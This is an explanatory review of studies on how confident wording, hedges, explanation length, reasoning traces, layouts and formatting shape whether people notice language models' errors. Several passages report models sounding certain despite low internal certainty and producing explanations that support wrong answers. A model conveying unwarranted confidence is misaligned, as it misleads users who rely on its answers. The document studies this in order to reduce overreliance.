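Greater accuracy reduces the harm even if programmers get no better at spotting errors. When a model is wrong 52% of the time and programmers miss 39% of its errors, about 20 of every 100 answers are wrong and go unnoticed. If the model were wrong only 5% of the time and programmers still missed 39% of its errors, the number would be about 2. Even if they missed every error, it would be 5.

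But programmers may also use many more answers and check each one less closely. Inc. Russia describes a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, of 377 engineers and team leaders in the United States and Europe. Half said the number of code changes submitted per developer had risen by at least 25% since their teams adopted AI tools. Although 82% said people still checked most or all AI-written code by hand, 58% said reviewers understood its general purpose but not every detail. An answer like the one about the C++ program could pass such a review because its general purpose was right and the error was in one condition.

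## Does a confident tone make wrong answers more believable?

ChatGPT's answers to programmers differed from the human answers in many ways, so the comparison could not show how much tone mattered. Tone is easier to isolate than most presentation features, because a few words can change how certain a sentence sounds without changing its claim. In experiments that vary those words, people rely much less on answers worded as uncertain. There is less evidence that adding confident wording makes an answer more believable, mainly because people already treat an ordinary answer as confident.

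### Hedges, boosters and plain statements

A booster, the opposite of a hedge, is a word or phrase that signals certainty, such as "definitely" or "I'm sure". A plain statement, such as "The capital is Nouakchott", contains neither. Some phrases, such as "I'm fairly sure", fall between the two.

People broadly agree on how these phrases rank. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) reports an experiment in which 94 people put numbers on 14 expressions of certainty or doubt. The researchers attached the expressions to statements that nobody could check, to limit the influence of participants' own opinions. On average, the numbers rose steadily with the certainty expressed.

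But people also use boosters when they know very little. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and only 104 times in answers, so a booster on these sites was poor evidence that the writer knew the answer. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 222 times per million words in questions and 436 times in answers. Someone asking for help might write "I'm sure it's something simple", while the person who replies suggests what "it could be".

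### An unmarked answer sounds confident

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how the opening phrase of an answer affects people's willingness to rely on it. They asked 25 people in the United States to imagine a trivia game in which an AI agent named Marvin offered help. The questions were about capital cities that few participants would know. Participants saw each question with only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

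On average, participants relied on Marvin 89.4% of the time when the reply began with a booster, 86.3% when it was a plain statement and 9.5% when it began with a hedge. The table shows some of the phrases.

| Opening of the reply | Participants who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I know it's" | 100% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| Plain statements, such as "The answer is" (average) | 86% |
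| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "It is possible it's" | 20% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |

Readers relied on a plain statement about as much as on one with "I'm sure it's". Adding an expression of certainty raised reliance by only 3 percentage points, while adding an expression of doubt lowered it by 77. This makes sense if readers expect a speaker who has doubts to mention them. That expectation is often reasonable with people, but not with the nine models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023, which rarely expressed certainty or doubt unless the prompt asked them to.

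Phrases in the middle of the range had less predictable effects. "It is likely it's" persuaded 68% of participants and "It is probable it's" only 24%, although the two mean nearly the same thing. Each participant accounts for 4 percentage points, so smaller differences between phrases may be due to chance.

These rates probably overstate the effect of tone in ordinary use. Participants never saw an answer, so the opening phrase was almost all they had to judge by. A real user can also read the answer and may know something about the subject. The design also can't measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, since an opening phrase is neither right nor wrong.

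In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave a similar task to bilingual speakers. For each of French, German and Japanese, 45 people answered 30 trivia questions in that language and 30 in English. Participants relied on replies with boosters 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The English figure is well below the 89% in the earlier experiment, so the rate seems to depend on who takes part and which phrases they see.

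Participants relied on replies with any kind of marker, including hedges, more in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers routinely soften what they say, so a phrase like "I think" may be weaker evidence of doubt. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, also hedged more in Japanese. When Rathi and colleagues prompted it to mark its certainty, hedges made up 59% of its markers in Japanese and about 4% in English. A Japanese reader could therefore see many more hedges than an English reader and still rely on more wrong answers.

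### Assertive answers seem to contain fewer errors

In an earlier study, people looked for mistakes in complete answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do everyday tasks. They gave the models hidden instructions to respond in different styles. One style was cautious and uncertain, as if the model were unfamiliar with the topic, and another was authoritative and persuasive.

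Paid online workers then marked whether each response contained a factual error. The researchers had instructed them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. To estimate the true error rate, the researchers also carefully checked a smaller set themselves, about 60 responses in each style.

| Style of response | Workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
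| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the most errors in the cautious responses and the fewest in the assertive ones. The researchers ranked the styles in the opposite order.

However, the content of the responses changed along with the tone. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. When the researchers asked one model how to make sloe gin, its cautious version answered that it didn't know and described how to make ordinary gin instead. The workers may have reacted to such differences as well as to tone. The researchers' ranking is also uncertain, because it depends on about 14 assertive and 6 cautious responses with errors, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. The workers missed many errors, but the study can't show how many more they missed because of the assertive tone.

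### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment that controlled the wording more closely. In it, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and most of them saw answers from a fictional search engine, AI System A. They could follow links in its answers and use any other source. The system was right on half the questions. Several of the same researchers later ran the experiment with the fictional model Theta.

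One group saw answers without hedges. A second group saw answers, half of which expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". A third group saw impersonal versions, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". A fourth group had no help from the system. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was as likely to be right as an unhedged one.

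Participants who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the system, less likely to agree with it, and gave more correct answers than those who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This result doesn't rule out an effect, but it is a reason to test exact wording. A reader might take "I'm not sure" as a warning about the system, but "It's not clear" as a comment on the state of medical knowledge.

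The rise in accuracy is surprising, because a random hedge doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. The system was right exactly half the time, so an equal drop in agreement with right and wrong answers would have left accuracy unchanged. The rise therefore suggests that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Kim and colleagues attributed the improvement to participants agreeing less with the system's wrong answers, although participants still accepted some of them. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is exploratory. Participants may have improved because they could check other sources. A hedge gives people a reason to check, and checking is more likely to change their minds about a wrong answer than about a right one.

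### Does a confident tone discourage people from looking for errors?

The experiments with Marvin and AI System A mainly tested the effect of adding doubt. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) also tested the effect of adding confidence, using step-by-step explanations with and without errors.

The researchers asked each of their 800 participants to judge one example, which had a picture and short description of a social situation, followed by a model's reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was acceptable, and its verdict. They started with reasoning they had checked for mistakes, left some of it intact, and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then varied the tone by changing individual words. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", confident versions used words such as "definitely"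 and "obvious", and neutral versions kept the original wording.

Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. The confident tone's effect was statistically significant. Tone did not significantly affect how much participants agreed with the verdict or how much they said they would trust the system. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 2.56 for the hedged tone and 2.70 for both the neutral and confident tones.

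The percentages appear to include explanations that contained no errors. Participants reported an error in 15.5% of these explanations, compared with 39.4% of those with a missing step, 66.3% with an invented detail and 69.0% with a contradiction. Some of the decline under a confident tone could therefore reflect fewer false alarms. But the tone had its largest effect on missing steps, which suggests it also made real errors easier to overlook.

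Participants noticed fewer errors when the tone was confident, but the study found no increase in reported trust. Among those who read flawed explanations, average trust was 3.12 for people who missed the error and 1.99 for people who noticed it. Even if missing the error caused that whole difference, a drop of 6.5 percentage points in error reports would raise average trust by only about 0.07 points. The study was too small to detect a change of that size, so a confident tone may have raised trust slightly.

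The results also come from moral judgments, where people often already have an opinion and no fact can settle the matter. Tone might matter more when readers know nothing about the subject, as in the trivia game. But the experiment shows one way confident wording can cause harm without making readers feel more trusting, because they may look less carefully for mistakes.

### Does a model's wording match its certainty?

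These reactions would serve readers well if models sounded confident only when they were likely to be right. To test whether they do, researchers compare a model's wording with its accuracy or with its internal certainty, the probability it assigns to its answer. To gauge certainty, they use information that users normally don't see, either reading this probability from the model's calculations or estimating certainty from how much its answers vary when they ask the same question many times.

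Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families to say how certain they were when answering multiple-choice questions. The models were right 53% of the time when they used boosters (words that express certainty) and 32% when they used hedges (words that express doubt). Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The wording therefore gave some indication of accuracy, but answers with boosters were still wrong almost half the time. The models also used boosters more often than hedges, in 20% of answers compared with 14%.

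Rathi and colleagues found a weaker connection between expressed certainty and accuracy in later models. GPT-4o got 81% of the English questions right overall and 89% of those on which it expressed strong certainty. The larger of two Llama 3.1 models from Meta got 67% right overall and 64% when it expressed strong certainty, so its strong wording didn't indicate a better answer. GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong more often in other languages than in English, at about 18% in Mandarin compared with 11% in English.

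In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) compared a model's wording with its internal certainty. They had GPT-4 judge political statements that professional fact-checkers had rated true or false. Then they used a program trained on human ratings to score how assertive the model's explanations sounded. The scores matched people's impressions well but correlated only very weakly with the model's internal certainty. The explanations sounded much too sure even when internal certainty was low.

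The stronger results for GPT-4o may partly reflect the task, because Rathi and colleagues prompted it to say how certain it was. A model may convey less about its certainty when it isn't asked to. But Yona and colleagues, as cited by Ghafouri and colleagues, found that models often answer decisively despite internal uncertainty and that prompts alone don't reliably fix this.

Park and colleagues measured how often six more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, use such wording. Across prompts that asked for reasoning, a statement of certainty or both, boosters appeared in roughly 35% to 50% of responses and hedges in 24% to 48%. So these models can hedge often, at least when a prompt encourages it. The counts do not show whether the hedges appear in the answers most likely to be wrong.

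Tone helps readers only if a model's wording matches its internal certainty and that certainty matches its chance of being right. A model can assign a high probability to a false answer, and confident wording would then reflect its internal certainty accurately but still mislead readers.

### Hedging everything or hedging selectively

A developer who wants to reduce overreliance could make a model hedge every answer, or only the answers that are likely to be wrong. To compare these options, suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and people rely on 86% of its plain answers and 10% of its hedged ones, roughly as they did in the experiment with Marvin. In the last column, the model hedges 70% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones.

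| | No hedges | Hedges on every answer | Selective hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people rely on (of 80) | 69 | 8 | 63 |
| Wrong answers that people rely on (of 20) | 17 | 2 | 7 |
| Discernment | 0 points | 0 points | 46 points |

Hedging everything prevents most overreliance, but it also leads people to reject or look up nearly all the right answers, so they gain little from asking. Selective hedging prevents more than half of the overreliance and leads people to reject or look up only 6 right answers.

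In this example, discernment equals (*b* − *a*) × (*u* − *h*), where *a* and *b* are the shares of right and wrong answers that the model hedges, and *u* and *h* are the rates at which people rely on unhedged and hedged answers. Discernment is zero if either the model hedges right and wrong answers equally often or people ignore hedges.

The formula assumes that people treat every hedged answer alike. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, even random hedges improved accuracy, probably because some participants checked the answers. A hedge on every answer might also prompt some checking, but readers may stop noticing a warning that is always there. People respond less to hedges in Japanese, where hedges are common, which is consistent with this, although it reflects the conventions of a language rather than fatigue with a chatbot.

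Routine disclaimers also don't tell the reader what is uncertain. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a scoring guide for models' medical answers, gives 2 points out of 5 to an answer that hedges generically, for example by telling the user to consult a doctor. An answer gets 4 points if its confidence fits the evidence and it separates what is established from what is uncertain or missing. For full marks, it must also explain the important sources of uncertainty and, where relevant, suggest a way to reduce it. The rubric is only a proposal, so it doesn't show that patients would make better decisions with higher-scoring answers.

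Zhou and colleagues tested selective hedging under ideal conditions. New groups of 25 people played 50 rounds with Marvin, this time seeing complete answers and learning after each round whether they had chosen well. In one group, every answer with a booster was right and every answer with a hedge was wrong. In the early rounds, this group relied on 94% of the boosted answers and 7% of the hedged ones. After about 20 rounds, it relied on 99% and nearly 1%.

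Another group saw five wrong answers with boosters during the first 20 rounds. On average, participants relied on such answers 73% of the time. The wording was completely reliable in the remaining 30 rounds, but participants made good choices in only 86% of them. They also relied on hedged answers somewhat more often than the group that had seen only reliable wording, although every hedged answer was wrong. Participants who instead saw five right answers with hedges recovered fully and made good choices in 98% of the later rounds. This suggests that confident errors do more lasting damage than needless hedges. But the groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who weren't trying, which probably raised the scores.

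Participants also had good reason to stay cautious after several confident errors, since they had no way of knowing that the wording had become reliable. Most chatbot users rarely get such feedback, so they would find it even harder to learn how reliable a model's hedges are.

Selective hedging is the better remedy if a model can identify its doubtful answers. If it can't, it will hedge right and wrong answers alike, and using percentages instead of words would not solve that problem.

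## Do longer answers and visible reasoning make errors harder to notice?

People become more confident in an answer when it comes with a longer explanation, even if the explanation doesn't help them tell whether the answer is right. The evidence on visible reasoning is more mixed. In one experiment, seeing a model's full reasoning led people to accept more right answers but no more wrong ones. A faulty step is also much easier to find in some layouts than in others.

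### What readers can tell from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well three models could identify their own doubtful answers, and how well readers could identify those answers from the models' explanations. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, while GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions.

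For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured a model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D. For the trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". They then picked about 350 questions per model, so that the model's confidence was low on some and high on others. This selection made the task harder than usual. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample.

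In the first experiment, 122 people each read the models' ordinary explanations for 40 answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They never saw the models' confidence. The researchers scored these estimates in two ways.

Expected calibration error shows whether confidence is at the right level. To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups by confidence and finds how far the average confidence in each group is from the share of answers that are right. The error is the average of these differences, weighted by group size:

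ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m* and *N* is the total. Suppose a reader gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right and 40 answers a 50% chance, and half the answers in each group are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.24.

The other measure, called AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It measures discernment using these ratings instead of decisions. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discernment scores 1.

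A reader can have almost no calibration error and still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. This would happen if someone gave every trivia answer a 63% chance of being right and about 63% of the answers were right.

Steyvers and colleagues computed both scores for the readers and for the models' own confidence. They measure the calibration gap as the difference in calibration error and the discrimination gap as the difference in AUC. The last column of the table gives readers' scores for explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence.

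| | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| AUC, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| AUC, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With default explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence distinguished the two fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, readers' calibration error came mostly from overestimating the models' accuracy.

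### Longer explanations and confidence

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the explanations. The researchers prompted the models to say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and combined each level of certainty with three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, in about nine words.

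Readers' confidence rose with the stated certainty, as other experiments on tone would suggest, and with the length of the explanation. The evidence for the effect of length was strong. The observed difference between long and short explanations was 25 times as probable if length had an effect as if it had none. For short explanations compared with no explanation, the ratio was over 100.

The longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word versions, and the data favoured no difference between them. Both scores were a little below the 0.59 or 0.60 for default explanations. This may be because the researchers assigned the statements of certainty without regard to the model's confidence, so the statements often misled readers.

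Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions after reading the explanations. Across both experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time and scored 51%, no better than GPT-3.5's 52%. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers used length as a cue without thinking much about the content. This is plausible, but the models wrote the long and short explanations separately, so their content differed too. In one physics question about two colliding carts, GPT-3.5 had correctly chosen A. When the researchers asked for a very short explanation of why it was unsure, the explanation gave D as the correct answer. The long version supported A, so a reader had good reason to find it more convincing.

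The researchers estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by reusing only the ratings from this experiment in which the two already matched. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was at most 65%, "sure" when it was above 75%, and "somewhat sure" in between. Matched wording closed about one-third to two-thirds of the discrimination gap, depending on the model.

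These results are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was still 0.65, compared with 0.59 for default explanations, so the improvement did not depend entirely on that choice.

Matched wording did not improve participants' own answers, because those who doubted the model rarely knew a better one. It would probably be more useful to people who can look the answer up.

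### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The experiment with the fictional model Theta tests the effect of adding an explanation more cleanly, because Kim and colleagues kept the answer the same. The table shows how often participants agreed with Theta.

| Theta's response | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
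| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Explanations increased agreement with both correct and wrong answers. The increase was larger for correct answers, so people became slightly better at telling the two apart, but Kim and colleagues do not report a significant difference between the two increases. It is safer to conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, right or wrong.

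Participants also found explanations of wrong answers as good as those of correct ones. When a response had no sources, they rated its justification at 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was correct and 5.51 if it was wrong. Adding an explanation to a wrong answer cut the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. An explanation can therefore make an error harder to notice, because satisfied readers are less likely to ask further questions.

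Sources were more useful because they raised agreement with correct answers and lowered it with wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, participants who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. More careful people may have been more likely to click, which could explain some of this difference. Adding an explanation to a wrong answer with sources raised agreement from 68.2% to 76.9%, reversing most of the drop that sources had produced.

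Some explanations contradicted the answers they were supposed to support. Theta's answer was that the skin contains more water than the lungs, but its explanation gave 64% for the skin and 83% for the lungs. Another answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

Participants were less likely to accept wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent, but they still agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanations were consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, and these had arisen by chance, so differences between the questions could account for part of the effect.

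### Reasoning traces and their summaries

A reasoning trace, the intermediate reasoning text a model produces, can leave out things that influenced the model's answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached that answer. A correct answer can also follow a faulty trace. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of the traces instead of the full text.

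Full reasoning traces can be very long. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small DeepSeek model that averaged over 15,000 tokens on mathematical questions. Much of a trace may be repetition. In one problem from the paper's own study, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. This takes two lines of arithmetic, but DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, used 65% of its steps to check and refine its answer.

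*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* compared full traces with other kinds of explanation in May 2026. The participants were high-school graduates, and the mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily solve the problem themselves. Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

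There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers, another saw them with the full reasoning trace, and a third saw them with a summary of the trace. A fourth group saw an argument for each answer that a different model had written afterwards. The last group saw arguments for and against each answer.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
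|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

The paper concludes that reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Its own figures do not support this conclusion for full traces. People who saw full traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answers, and about the same share of wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as the people who saw arguments on both sides.

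The study's main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. It was 43.9% with an argument for the answer, 43.6% with a summary, 41.9% with a full trace and 40.9% with arguments on both sides. The researchers suggest that people without an explanation knew too little to judge the answers, which implies that the explanations helped.

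Arguments on both sides may still prevent overreliance better, since people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each percentage in the table comes from only about 100 judgments, so a 7-point difference between two groups could easily be due to chance, and the ranking of the explanations is uncertain.

The study better supports the idea that a convincing trace can mislead. In 56.5% of cases, participants said the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. In those cases they accepted 86.7% of the answers, but only 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. The researchers caution that most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a general distrust of those answers led to more correct judgments.

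Participants most often rated the argument for the answer as helpful for understanding how the model had reached it (83% of cases), but a different model had written that argument and had no part in producing the answer. People's sense that they understand how a model reached an answer is therefore a poor guide to whether they do.

### Why plausible steps can hide an error

In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, people used ChatGPT to answer questions while thinking aloud. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and each later square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT answered incorrectly because it assumed the wrong board size. The participant accepted the answer at first and discovered the mistake only after checking sources.

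A reader who checked this answer step by step could find every doubling correct. The mistake was in an assumption that the steps relied on but gave no reason to question. It would have been easier to catch by asking how big a Go board is than by checking the arithmetic.

An omitted step is also hard to notice, because nothing on the page looks wrong. Park and colleagues suggest that readers supply the missing step themselves, as they do in everyday conversation, where people rarely spell out every step of an argument. Readers who like the conclusion have little reason to look for a gap. In that experiment, agreement with the model's verdict was the strongest influence on reported trust, even when the reasoning was flawed.

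The way a model writes an explanation can make errors even harder to notice. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that once a model has committed to an answer, it continues with text that is likely to follow that answer, so the explanation supports the answer whether or not it is right. The false-trust study suggests that readers also mistake the familiar problem-solving phrases in reasoning traces for a sign of competent reasoning. Neither paper tested its suggestion directly.

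Length can also hide an error because readers have time to check only some of the claims. Suppose an answer contains one false claim and a reader checks three claims at random. The reader has a 60% chance of finding the false one among 5 claims, but only a 15% chance among 20. Errors also become more likely as steps are added. If each of 20 steps independently has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only 67%, so a reader who correctly judges each step very likely to be true could still be too confident in the whole answer.

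But a longer answer can also make an error easier to notice. In the Brazil example, the explanation included the two population figures that refute the answer, whereas a bare "yes" would have given readers nothing to check. Whether a longer explanation hides or exposes an error depends on whether readers can find the part that reveals it.

### Which layouts expose a faulty step?

Lim, Shin and Hong compared six ways of laying out a model's reasoning (*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, 2026). They used 27 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, and inserted one mistake, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, into some of the solutions. Fifty people recruited in university classes then tried to identify the faulty step or say there was none.

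Participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time when the model worked through the problem step by step, and 90.5% of the time when it split the problem into smaller questions and answered them in order. They found it only 57.1% of the time when the model wrote a plan and then carried it out, and 52.2% of the time when it applied a general template to the problem. One possible reason is that a plan or template adds sensible-looking text that contains no calculation, so readers have more to search through.

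Participants also wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of the correct step-by-step solutions, 19.2% of the correct solutions with a plan and 20.8% of those split into smaller questions. Each person saw each layout only once in this task, so these differences come from a handful of responses.

Lim and colleagues emphasise that the layout people preferred was not the one that helped them most. The evidence of a preference is weak, since the plan-based layout got 26% of the votes and the step-by-step one 22%, a difference of two people. A better reason not to rely on preference is that people were far better at finding errors in one layout than in the other, although the two were almost equally popular.

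Real users would probably find fewer errors than these participants. The researchers asked participants to look for a mistake and showed them the same problem in all six layouts, so participants could notice when two solutions disagreed. The layouts also differed in length, wording and detail because each required a different prompt.

Interactive displays can help people find errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants identified the exact faulty step 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph and 66.1% with ordinary step-by-step text. The study's interfaces included playback controls and a problem summary, which let people concentrate on the relevant steps instead of reading everything.

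People who understand a reasoning trace better do not necessarily judge its answer better. Felder and colleagues turned DeepSeek-R1's traces into interactive diagrams that grouped the steps into phases, each with a short summary. Their 18 participants described the model's strategy better with the diagrams than with the plain text, and found the work less demanding. They were no better at judging whether the answers were correct, but the problems were so easy that 17 of the 18 judged correctly with the plain text, so the study could not have shown much improvement.

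### Padding or completeness?

Readers who prefer longer answers may be responding to what the answers contain. A longer answer to a medical question might mention an exception that a shorter one omits, and a complete proof is easier to check than one that skips steps. If longer answers are also more often right, it is sensible to trust them more.

Readers can see how detailed an answer is, but they often can't tell what it leaves out. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed participants two answers to the same question, one of which used better source material or covered more of the topic. Participants judged the better answer more trustworthy in only 84 of 300 comparisons. In their comments, they often said they favoured the weaker answer because it was clearer, more detailed or more practical.

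The researchers then added truthful notes, for example that an answer covered only one aspect of the topic or had no traceable source. Participants now chose the better answer in 165 of the 300 comparisons. The study was small, with 21 online workers, six of whom made three-fifths of the comparisons. The notes also nearly revealed which answer was better. Still, the result suggests that some readers would value completeness more if they could recognise it.

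To separate padding from completeness, an experiment has to vary the number of words and the amount of content independently. The researchers could start with a list of relevant facts and write four versions of each answer:

| | Few relevant facts | All relevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer words | Brief and incomplete | Concise and complete |
| More words | Padded and incomplete | Padded and complete |

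Comparing padded answers with unpadded ones that give the same facts shows whether readers trust length, and comparing complete answers with incomplete ones of the same length shows whether they trust content. The padding must add no claims, only restatement and similar filler, and independent raters should check this. The tone should also stay the same, because a few confident words could account for the whole difference in trust.

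To test whether length hides errors, the experiment would also need wrong versions that all contain the same mistake, and participants should have to say where it is. Otherwise a reader who rejects a long answer because it is tedious would count as having noticed the mistake.

None of the experiments on models' explanations described above had this design. Research on peer review, in which scientists assess each other's papers, has come closer. Steyvers and colleagues cite an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues in which people found longer reviews more persuasive and informative even when they contained the same information as shorter ones. This is evidence that padding alone can impress readers, but it doesn't show whether padding also makes them miss mistakes.

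## Do formatting and citations raise trust regardless of content?

Voters in preference arenas favour answers with more bold text, but we can't tell from their votes whether the bold text is the reason. In randomised experiments on citations, people trusted answers with links slightly more than answers without them. In one of these experiments, participants checked where the links led for fewer than one in ten answers.

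### How an arena separates style from the rest

Arenas usually turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each language model a score, β, and predicts the chance that model A beats model B from the difference between their scores:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote between them. The arena computes the scores that best fit all the votes, then rescales them to make them easier to read. On the scale used in *RSI Arena* (2026), a model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the votes between them.

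Giving each model a single score is a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1.8 million votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied. Correcting for this barely changed the models' order.

A bigger concern here is that the score absorbs everything that wins votes, including length and layout. In August 2024 LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), introduced a correction called style control. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, it adds a term for each style feature:

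P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δ_f)

Here Δ_f is the difference between the two answers in feature *f*, such as the amount of bold text, and γ_f is the weight of that feature. The method can separate a model's score from the weight of bold text because a model doesn't format all its answers alike. If models win more often when their answers contain more bold text than their rivals', the weight for bold text goes up.

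LMSYS adjusted its leaderboard for length and for the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases, a method it calls style control. Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, and none of the other three exceeded 0.031. With style control, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

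### What French voters preferred

The most detailed analysis of this kind comes from Compar:IA, an arena the French government runs. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examined 137,293 French-language votes in which the user picked a winner. It measured only the text the user could see when voting.

The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) changed when it exceeded the other answer by one standard deviation in a feature. The first column of figures gives estimates with each formatting feature analyzed on its own, the second with all five analyzed together, and the third with length and several measures of language added. All the estimates adjust for which models wrote the answers.

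| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

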